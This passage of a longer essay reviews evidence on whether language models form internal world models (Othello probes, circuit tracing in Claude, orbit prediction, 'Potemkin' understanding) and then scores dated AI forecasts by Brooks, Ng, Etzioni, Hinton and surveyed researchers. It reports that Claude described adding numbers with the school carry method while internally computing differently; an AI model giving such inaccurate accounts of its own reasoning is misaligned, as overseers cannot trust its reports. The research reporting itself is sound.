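The researchers scored each edit by comparing the network's most likely moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. In the table, the reachable and unreachable positions are from Li and colleagues, and the vector edits are from Nanda and colleagues.

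| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| One disc changes color, reachable position | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| One disc changes color, unreachable position | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| One disc changes color, by adding a vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| One disc disappears, by adding a vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The unreachable positions are the best evidence. No legal game leads to them, so the network can't have learned which moves usually follow them, yet it chose the moves that the rules would allow there.

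Later work suggests that the result holds for other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe worked even on a transformer with a single layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and concluded that all had learned the layout of the board.

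But the network seems to combine its representation of the board with shortcuts when it chooses moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often computed the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Changing the board representation still changed the moves in these late positions, which suggests that the network was still using it.

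### Tracing a fact through Claude

Ordinary text is much harder to study than Othello, which has exact rules and only 64 squares, but there is similar evidence from language models. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites a finding by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that Meta's Llama-2 encodes geographic location and calendar time linearly. This evidence comes from probes, so it doesn't show whether the model uses these representations.

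Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, went further with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. A language model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute that approximately reproduces the model's activity using 30 million "features," many of which become active for one recognizable thing, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. They then used a method called circuit tracing to map the intermediate steps for a given prompt, calculating how strongly each active feature increased or decreased the activity of other features and the likelihood of the final answer. Because the map describes the substitute, they checked it by suppressing or adding features in Claude itself.

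Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is," Claude correctly continued with "Austin." The map showed that Claude had both memorized that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin" and worked out that Dallas is in Texas, then recalled the capital of Texas. A direct path led from Dallas to Austin, and another ran through features for Texas.

To test the second path, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento," the capital of California. The prompt still contained the word "Dallas," so a model that relied only on the link between "Dallas" and "Austin" would not have switched to "Sacramento."

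They found something similar when Claude wrote a rhyming second line to follow "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second, and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers substituted a different planned word in 25 poems, Claude ended the line with it 70% of the time. A model trained to predict one word at a time can therefore plan ahead, though the researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined.

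These cases are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues call them existence proofs and estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic adds that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts, and that people need a few hours to understand each result. Claude 3.5 Haiku also isn't a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense, because it had further training after it learned to predict text.

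Some of the evidence on keeping track of objects, which GPT-3 failed to do in the dry-cleaning example, comes from models trained only to predict text. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), a 2024 study found circuits for tracking objects in such models, though only in texts where nothing moves. Text-only models with up to 175 billion weights had failed tests in which objects move between boxes. The 2026 paper found the ability to track objects in models with under a billion weights, which did better than people on natural stories. So it seems unlikely that the earlier models failed because they were too small.

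### Predicting orbits without gravity

The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment about planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around stars and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. It did so almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). They wanted to know whether it had also learned the law that produced the orbits,

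*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *F* is the force between a planet and its star, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

Probes can't easily show which quantities a network relies on, because many different ones may be readable from the same activations. Vafa and colleagues instead trained the network further on some of the true forces and examined its predictions for the rest. A network that had organized what it learned around Newton's law should need very few examples to predict the others accurately. They then used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions.

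The network predicted forces poorly, and the program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. When a simple method was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times, so the examples were sufficient to recover the law.

A light planet's path doesn't depend on its own mass, so the network had no way to infer that mass, which might have made the test unfair. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the further training, so that only the distance still varied. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong.

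Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed how the network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and a network starts training without any information that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that the network never learned these relationships well. They gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added some noise during training, and varied how many past positions each network received.

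| Past positions visible | Shape of the ellipse (*R*² of a linear probe) | Force (*R*² of a linear probe) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The network fitted an ellipse when it was given a long history of positions, as Johannes Kepler did in the 17th century. When it was given only two positions, it computed the force, as in Newton's physics. The ellipse gave better long-range predictions, so training a network only to predict would tend to favor it.

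This is a good explanation of the failure, but the success is less impressive than it looks. Over a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is roughly

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × (Δ*t*)².

A network that sees only two positions has to compute the acceleration to predict the next one, and acceleration is force divided by mass. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes. They did not show that their network could apply the force to a new task, which was the test the original network failed.

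Fitting an ellipse is still more than memorizing positions. Mitchell and Krakauer describe the progress from Ptolemy to Kepler to Newton as a model of how human understanding develops toward compact explanations of causes. By that comparison, the networks with a long history had reached Kepler's stage.

### "Enough of" the board

Vafa and colleagues also studied Othello. They gave each board position a random label, trained networks further on 100 labeled examples, and checked whether two games that reach the same position got the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. When they trained a network to write out the whole board, the board it produced often contained mistakes but still gave exactly the right set of legal moves. They wrote that the network had recovered "enough of"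 the board to calculate the next move.

But their results also show that the network had learned a lot about the board. They trained transformers to identify which color had more discs, which isn't needed to predict legal moves. One that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights. Both findings make sense if training to predict produces a partial model of the world that is most accurate where accuracy helps prediction.

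Large language models also had trouble predicting forces. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at 10 of them, and asked them to predict the force at the other times. The predictions were mostly poor, although any of the models could have stated Newton's law if asked. The models had to infer that the numbers were forces, because the prompt didn't include this.

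### Right definitions, wrong uses

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, studied this gap between stating something and using it. The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements. The researchers argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few predictable ways. Someone who can define a haiku can nearly always recognize one, so we don't need to check. If models can misunderstand things in ways that people never do, we learn much less from giving them the same exam.

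"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked whether the word rhymed, correctly answered that it didn't.

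After defining a concept correctly, models still failed 40% of the time both when they had to produce an example under given conditions and when they had to edit one. They got about 28% of the questions on recognizing examples wrong, which is reported as a 55% failure rate on a scale where guessing counts as 100%.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and later to judge which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while two models trained to reason, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the others at using concepts, so a model can be consistent and still be wrong.

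The study has no human scores for comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes. This is plausible for rhyme, but less so for psychological biases, where the task included judging online forum posts about whether someone was overreacting. People who can define the sunk cost fallacy still often commit it. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

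Models may fail partly because they form representations they don't use. When a prompt gives familiar words completely new meanings, a model's activations for those words can rearrange to fit. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models often couldn't use these new representations, and that even leading reasoning models did so only imperfectly. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a few worked examples in the prompt get models to use them. That would help explain why the wording of a question can matter so much.

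### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

Models don't reliably report how they get their answers. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

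Lindsey and colleagues explain that Claude learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways. Its explanations imitate the ones people write. An explanation, whether fluent or muddled, is therefore weak evidence of whether a model understands internally, though this doesn't mean that Claude can't add.

Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a small set of representations that Claude can report on, control and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing, according to the summary carried by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The addition in the earlier study may have been part of this automatic processing.

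The addition circuit also bears on Bender and Koller's argument that their octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. Claude uses a small table for last digits, much like the one people memorize, and applies it in very different contexts. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in a list of academic references, where Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the correct year, 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The words "Polymer" and "36" don't look like a sum, so it is hard to describe this as stitching together bits of old text.

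### What is left of "nothing more"

"Correlations between words" fairly describes what a language model has to learn from. Rothschild points out that in 1988 critics of neural networks were already calling their learning "a sort of statistical modeling", which they considered a serious limitation. The mistake was to assume that a network trained on correlations could contain only a list of them. The Othello network was trained only on the order of moves, yet it formed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose its next move, even in positions that no game could reach.

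So "nothing more" is false as a claim about what this kind of training can produce. Marcus compared waiting for internal models to emerge from text to waiting for a miracle, and that comparison has aged badly for the same reason. It is still unknown whether "nothing more" was true of GPT-3 in 2020, although GPT-3's ability to do sums it had not seen is evidence against it.

A weaker version of the claim has held up well, namely that the models inside these networks are often incomplete, mixed with shortcuts, and hard to apply to new problems. Marcus wanted detailed models that a system could rely on, and neither the orbit network nor the chatbots in the Potemkin study had them. Language models therefore have internal understanding of some things and not others. Researchers have to establish it case by case, and they haven't done so for most of what current models do.

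### Why this doesn't settle meaning

None of these experiments shows that a model's words refer to anything. The Othello network has a structure that matches a board, but the researchers connected the two when they trained their probes on real positions. The same structure would match any game with the same rules, whatever pieces it used. Bender and Koller could accept every Othello result and still say that the network had learned only relations among symbols.

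Claude's features for Texas raise the same problem. When Claude answers the question about Dallas, they play the role that a belief about Texas would. These features and the map in Llama-2 are evidence of reference if a representation can be about something by sharing its structure. But if meaning requires an intention to communicate, Claude would also need intentions, and replacing its Texas features with California ones doesn't show whether it has them.

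## How dated forecasts turned out

People still disagree about how dated forecasts turned out. These should be easier to judge than claims about meaning, because anyone can check them once the date arrives. The best record of the view that progress would be slow is the list of dated predictions that the roboticist Rodney Brooks published on January 1, 2018. He promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050.

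### The case for slow progress

Brooks had run MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners. Brooks (2017) said he would never have entered the field if he hadn't thought human-like AI was possible in principle. His doubts came from the history of technology, and he cited the futurist Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He gave GPS as an example. The United States began launching GPS satellites in 1978 to help it aim bombs and first used the system in war in 1991, but the military did not generally accept it until the early 2000s. By 2017, Brooks's watch could record which side of the street he had run along. He thought people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s, and were doing so again in 2017.

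In the post that introduced his list, Brooks added a rule of thumb that a technology nobody has demonstrated in a lab is a long, long way off, and one that exists only as a prototype is still a long way off. A technology may arrive fairly soon if people already use versions of it on a large scale and most of the remaining work is gradual improvement. Even then, adoption can be slow. Engineers defined a new addressing system for the internet in 1996 because the old one was going to run out of addresses. By Brooks's rule, the switch would have been finished by about 2010, but in 2014 the old system still carried 99% of the traffic.

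He said AI was less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence, and admitted that he had made the number up. He was more careful with dates. His forecasts gave the earliest year something would happen ("no earlier than 2028"), the latest ("by 2027"), or, in a few cases, both. For everything he did not expect before 2050, he wrote "not in my lifetime."

| Forecast | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's view in 2026 |
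|---|---|---|
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration yet |
| A robot that physically helps old people with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, called early |
| A robot that takes a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use 2028 | Correct, called early |
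| A driverless taxi service with fixed stops in a major US city | No earlier than 2022 | Correct, because remote staff help the cars |
| The same, with free choice of stops | No earlier than 2032 | Something similar exists, but with remote staff |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, called early |
| A conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repetition | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic |
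| The "next big thing" beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Correct: language models, 2023 |

### Robots were slower than Brooks expected

The robot forecasts have held up best. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reported that nobody had demonstrated a home robot that could handle both clutter and even a single step. Amazon's Astro and Matic's vacuum cleaner navigate well but can't handle steps. He did not count small four-legged robots that scramble over obstacles, because they are unsafe around children and can't do anything else.

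By mid-2026 Brooks was confident enough to mark his 2028 dates for elder care and package delivery as correct, 18 months early. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no robot that could reliably do even one of the elder care tasks, such as helping someone out of bed. The food delivery robots on some sidewalks need at least three people for each order: someone to load the food, the customer to take it out, and a remote operator to step in when there is trouble.

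Brooks scores his own forecasts and is strict about what counts as a demonstration. He calls many videos of humanoid robots "theater," filmed on sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. But robot companies have a strong financial incentive to prove him wrong, and as of January 2026 their plans for robots in customers' homes still relied on a person controlling the robot remotely.

Brooks now says that his dates for home robots on sale, 2030 and 2035, are "in real danger" because nobody has shown one in a lab. Strictly speaking, a delay can't prove him wrong, since "no earlier than 2030" would still be true if the robot arrived in 2060. But he evidently also meant his dates as rough guesses about when things would happen, and several of those guesses were too early. He can therefore say both that his forecasts held up well and that he was "a little too optimistic."

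### Is a taxi driverless if someone can help it?

In October 2020 Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Brooks had said this would not happen in a major city before 2022. (His later scorecards give the date as 2021, apparently by mistake.) In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) refused to count the service because Waymo employees oversaw the cars remotely. He could also have objected that Chandler is not a major city.

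He had a good reason to care about the remote staff, because companies wanted driverless taxis so that they would not have to pay drivers. Brooks (2024) cites a New York Times report that Cruise, a rival service owned by General Motors, had 1.5 workers for every car, and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive replied that its cars received remote help only 2% to 4% of the time, and that the staffing figure included people who cleaned and charged them. Waymo's cars also send requests to remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they sent so many requests to confirm that traffic lights were out that staff replied late and waiting cars blocked intersections.

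The forecast about driverless taxis that let riders choose where to stop is harder to defend. Brooks did not expect such a service before 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had one in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this," although its cars were more restricted than human drivers in where they would stop. Brooks (2025) introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing," instead of marking the forecast wrong. It covers things that seem to have arrived early but depend on people behind the scenes.

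In mid-2026 he loosened the definition to allow remote helpers, but only for the forecast about 50 cities. This made it easier for Waymo to prove him wrong, which is to his credit, and the forecast still looks likely to hold. Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to add another 40 during 2027. But if that forecast allows remote helpers, the 2032 forecast should too, and by that standard he was too pessimistic by about eight years.

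### Language models as the "next big thing"

Brooks also expected a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning," and thought someone had probably already published papers about it. In January 2024 he declared this forecast correct, because language models had become the big thing in 2023 and Google's transformer paper had appeared in 2017. He admitted he had been lucky with the dates.

But language models are a form of deep learning. As Brooks explains in his own 2026 scorecard, they are built on the same kind of network, with many more layers. Taken literally, the forecast is still unfulfilled. In January 2018, before the outcome was known, a reader named Yann objected that deep learning was not going away. Brooks answered that he had meant only that the hype around it would burst and that AI would get "a new poster child." Language models certainly became the new poster child, but excitement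 about deep learning kept growing.

Brooks got the date of the next big thing right but did not recognize the technology. In January 2021, seven months after GPT-3 came out, he wrote that he saw no real candidates. He listed GPT-3 among the "overhyped stupidities" and predicted that its random rants would keep it out of "any serious product." GitHub began selling a programming assistant based on a descendant of GPT-3 in June 2022, and ChatGPT followed that November. As late as January 2023, Brooks guessed that the next big thing might be neurosymbolic AI.

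By contrast, Brooks may have judged his forecast about conversation too harshly. In January 2024 he said that half of it had come true. ChatGPT did not fall into obvious patterns, but it remembered nothing beyond the current conversation. Two years later he called the forecast too optimistic, saying that language models still had no proper memory of past events. By then ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, a feature that OpenAI had expanded in April 2025. A reader going by the 2018 wording could reasonably say that the forecast came true on time, but Brooks was asking for an agent that seems to understand people's lives, emotions and expectations.

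In 2018 he wrote that a good conversational program would spread fast, because many people already had devices such as Amazon's Echo at home. Chatbots did spread fast, through phones and browsers that people already had. But he underestimated what the programs would be able to do. He expected AI to consist of "point solutions," each good at one job, "for a long, long time to come," whereas a single language model can now translate, write software and prove theorems.

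### Ng, Etzioni, Piekniewski and Horgan

In February 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It was the best-known remark of the period about distant dangers from AI. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he guessed that the problem might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, though he added "I don't know." He was much more worried about jobs. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he made the same comparison a year later, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) quotes it again.

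It is too early in 2026 to judge Ng's forecast of "hundreds of years, maybe thousands, I don't know", but his practical advice has aged badly. He said he didn't know how to work productively on something so far off, and AI companies now employ teams to study whether their models deceive people or resist control. His evidence was that translation programs had been trained on more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet translated far worse than people. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Programs now translate well, though they still need far more text than a person does.

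Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to show that most experts did not expect superintelligence soon. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the main American AI association sent 193 of its fellows his question in March 2016, about when "we" would achieve an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who answered, none said within 10 years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. No such system existed by March 2026, so they were right about the first ten years. The other answers can't be scored before 2041 unless someone builds one sooner.

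Etzioni made too much of the result. "More than 25 years" covers both 2042 and 2500, and someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away can still want to prepare for it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist well known for worrying about superintelligence, had picked that answer himself, as he and Allan Dafoe pointed out in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

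*The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016) describes Etzioni's $50,000 contest to write a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of New York's eighth-grade science exam. No entry scored above 60%, which Etzioni took as a sign that AI was far from reasoning across a broad range of tasks. In 2019 his institute's program, Aristo, scored more than 90% on the questions without diagrams. Etzioni also predicted that driving would be a hobby in 25 years, a forecast that comes due in 2041.

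Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, wrote in May 2018 that an AI winter was well on its way. He argued that deep learning was delivering shrinking gains for ever more computing power, and that driverless cars were in trouble. One of Uber's test cars had killed a pedestrian in Arizona two months earlier. Piekniewski compared an AI winter to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to come eventually, though nobody can say when. A forecast with no date can't be proved wrong, because a slump in 2035 would fit it too. But "well on its way" suggests something fairly close, and investment in AI was far higher in 2026 than in 2018. Brooks warned similarly in January 2024 that another winter might be "just around the corner," and none had come by the end of 2026.

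Horgan guessed in 2020 that machines will always remain "mere machines," but this can't be tested because he gave no date and didn't specify what a machine would have to do to prove him wrong. His story about Hayes-Roth is a fair reminder that experts have been wrong about AI before, but a failed prediction from 1984 is little evidence about the networks of 2020.

### What enthusiasts promised

In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would be better than radiologists within five years. Brooks replies that this was not true after five years and was still not true in 2025, when the world needed more radiologists than ever. Hinton also said that it might take ten years, which people usually leave out, but those ten years have also passed.

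Networks can match radiologists at some narrow tasks, such as finding a particular abnormality on a scan, but radiologists also interpret unusual cases, compare scans with a patient's history and advise other doctors. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology in 2025, so following Hinton's advice would have made a shortage worse. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

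The promises about driverless cars did even worse. Brooks has kept a list of forecasts by car makers and technology companies since March 2017. By his count in the January 2026 scorecard, 18 of the 20 had come due and none had come true, even late. His strict definition of "driverless" partly explains this result, but most of the forecasts would have failed under a looser one too. Ford, for example, promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels working as taxis by 2021. Argo AI, the company developing the technology for Ford, shut down in 2022.

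Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none. By Brooks's count, 2024 was the eleventh year in a row that Musk promised full self-driving for the following year. In mid-2026, according to Brooks, Tesla's taxis still had an employee in the car or following close behind in another one.

Waymo succeeded by expanding a few cities at a time, though it stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. Anyone who predicted in 2017 that driverless taxis would exist within ten years was right, but the taxis have not come close to replacing ordinary cars.

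### What surveyed researchers expected

Skeptics and enthusiasts became known partly because their views were extreme, so ordinary researchers' forecasts are a useful comparison. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked people who had published at two major AI conferences when machines would be able to do various tasks. They contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 replied. Slate Star Codex considered the respondents a good cross-section of mainstream opinion in the field. The dates below are median estimates of when a task would have a 50% chance of being possible.

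| Task | Forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by 2022 |
| Translate most texts as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | About 2023 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2024 | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | 2022 or 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after practicing only as much as they have | 2034 | No known case |
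| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Partly, by 2026 |

In the Go question, Grace and colleagues asked about a program that had played only as many games as a top professional, perhaps 50,000. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol when the survey went out, but it had played something like a hundred million games against itself. Some news reports left out the limit on games and presented the forecast as already wrong.

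The researchers were almost exactly right about translation, but their forecast for essays was about three years too late and their forecast for mathematics was decades too late. In late 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam, the hardest mathematics contest for American undergraduates. The best student had scored 90. Those problems had been public for a year, but a system from the startup Axiom solved all twelve of the December 2025 problems within days of the exam.

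Whether machines have met the last item depends on how strictly one reads "routinely and autonomously," which included choosing what to prove. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis far exceeded what a top journal requires, but Alpöge guided Claude toward it. Even on a strict reading, 2059 now looks much too late.

Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. When they asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, the answer was 122 years. The two questions are similar, so such different answers probably mean that respondents had no firm forecast in mind. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that researchers who had studied in Asia expected AI to outdo people at every task in 30 years, while those who had studied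 in North America expected it in 74. Yet more than half of the respondents thought they didn't disagree much with the typical researcher.

Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT, and the forecast date for AI that can do every task hardly moved, from 2061 to 2060. In late 2023, with 2,778 respondents, the date moved up to 2047. Researchers therefore responded to new evidence but didn't anticipate it, and their forecasts for mathematics were still too late. The 2023 respondents thought AI would take about 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved three years later.

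### How to score a forecast

These comparisons don't account for how sure people were. Someone who gives a 60% chance to something that doesn't happen makes a smaller mistake than someone who says it will obviously happen. Calibration is how closely confidence matches results. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives things a 20% chance, about a fifth of them happen.

The Brier score measures the size of a forecaster's errors. For each question, take the probability *f* that the forecaster gave and compare it with the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't. Then square the differences and average them over all *N* questions:

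*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*f* − *o*)².

A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% earns 0.25.

Suppose that in 2018 three people had each estimated how likely four things were to exist by the end of 2025. The people and their estimates are invented, but the outcomes are real.

| By the end of 2025 | Skeptic | Enthusiast | Third forecaster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that writes a good school essay | 20% | 80% | 80% | 1 |
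| A program that translates like a fluent amateur | 20% | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| A robot that can get around almost any home | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| A robot that brings a package indoors from a van | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0 |

The skeptic's squared errors are 0.64 for each of the two programs and 0.04 for each of the two robots, an average of 0.34. The enthusiast's are 0.04 for each program and 0.64 for each robot, so the average is the same. Both would have done better by saying 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. The third forecaster, who expected more from software than from robots, scores 0.04.

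Adding two more questions about robots, one on helping old people out of bed and one on dexterous hands for general sale, improves the skeptic's score to 0.24 and worsens the enthusiast's to 0.44, because neither technology existed by the end of 2025. Two more questions about mathematics would have had the opposite effect. An overall ranking of skeptics and enthusiasts therefore depends heavily on who chooses the questions.

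### Why Brooks's forecasts are hard to score

Brooks's forecasts can't be given a Brier score because he gave no probabilities. "No earlier than 2028" might mean that he thought an earlier arrival was impossible, or only that he thought it was unlikely. Such a forecast is also wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. A person who knew nothing about robots but wrote "no earlier than 2100" next to every item on Brooks's list would have received correct marks for years.

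His forecasts deserve more credit than that because they contradicted what other people were saying at the time. When car companies were promising driverless cars by 2020 or 2021, predicting "no earlier than 2022" was informative and risky. Being right about things that nobody was promising soon is less impressive. Several of the forecasts also depend on whether cars can drive themselves, so one correct judgment about driverless cars can count as several correct forecasts.

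Forecasts with both an earliest and a latest date are better because they can be wrong if the event comes too early or too late. Brooks predicted dexterous robot hands between 2030 and 2040, and described them clearly enough for a stranger to check. His window for the "next big thing" was only four years, but he left it to himself to decide what counted. He also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would have stories that the era of deep learning was over. Brooks scored this as correct, citing an article in The Economist about AI's limitations. That score is generous, since criticizing the hype is not the same as announcing the end of an era. Stories announcing the end of deep learning would also have been wrong.

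### Did skeptics do worse?

Skeptics' forecasts did worse on language, programming and mathematics. Brooks didn't recognize the importance of GPT-3 when it appeared, and AI passed Etzioni's science exam after three years. Enthusiasts' forecasts did worse on anything that involved moving around in the physical world or replacing a whole profession. Companies delivered driverless cars years late or not at all, and hospitals still train radiologists.

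The surveyed researchers expected robots to fold laundry sooner than they did and expected AI to do mathematics much later than it did, so skeptics were not alone in underestimating what networks could do with symbols. Nor were skeptics too pessimistic about technology in general, since Brooks expected engineers to make faster progress on robots for the elderly than they did.

Too few people gave probabilities for anyone to say which side was better calibrated overall. The record is clearer within a single field, and it gives a reason to ask, for any forecast, whether the machine has to produce text that someone can check or do a physical task, such as helping an old man out of the bath safely.

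## Reasoning errors behind the failed claims

The skeptics who misjudged language models had usually described the existing systems accurately. GPT-2 could not add, and Google Translate did mix up "his" and "her." The skeptics went wrong when they predicted what would happen next from what they had seen. Six kinds of inference account for most of the failed claims. Each is sometimes valid, so it matters what would have justified it.

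### From one system to a whole method

Bender and Koller took GPT-2's wrong sums as evidence about every language model trained only on text, and GPT-3 proved them wrong within months. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Samuel Bowman of New York University describes a similar mistake made with outdated evidence. A prize-winning 2020 paper supported a claim about "current deep learning systems" with Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, which had fooled the reading programs of 2017. On one set of those passages, the best of the 2017 programs scored 39 out of 100, while BERT scored 64 and a 2019 network called XLNet scored 69.

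Bowman also sampled ten language model analysis papers from a 2021 conference, and none covered a model released after the summer of 2019. Anyone who reads such papers alongside announcements of the newest models is comparing the weaknesses of older models with the successes of newer ones, and may decide that the successes are fake.

Inferring from a failure that a method will never succeed is sound if the cause of the failure will remain however far people extend the method. That is hard to establish, even with good evidence. In 2018 a team at Brown University wrote of a "fundamental inability" after training nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network still performed at chance after a million.

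Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, kept the same network designs and changed only the training procedure. They split training into short episodes in which the network practiced on a few images with one kind of shape and then judged new ones. The procedure favored starting weights that let the network learn well from a little practice. When they left one kind of shape out of training and tested on it, the network scored about 95% or more for seven of the ten kinds. With ordinary training on the same images, the networks mostly stayed near 50%. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, had already reached nearly perfect scores on unfamiliar shapes with transformers. Both results are consistent with a narrower claim, that convolutional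 networks don't learn the relation when trained in the usual way.

### Why nobody used GPT-3 for email

In mid-2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write articles or legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake them. This was close to true. A few companies sold GPT-3 tools for writing advertising copy, but office workers and lawyers hardly used GPT-3.

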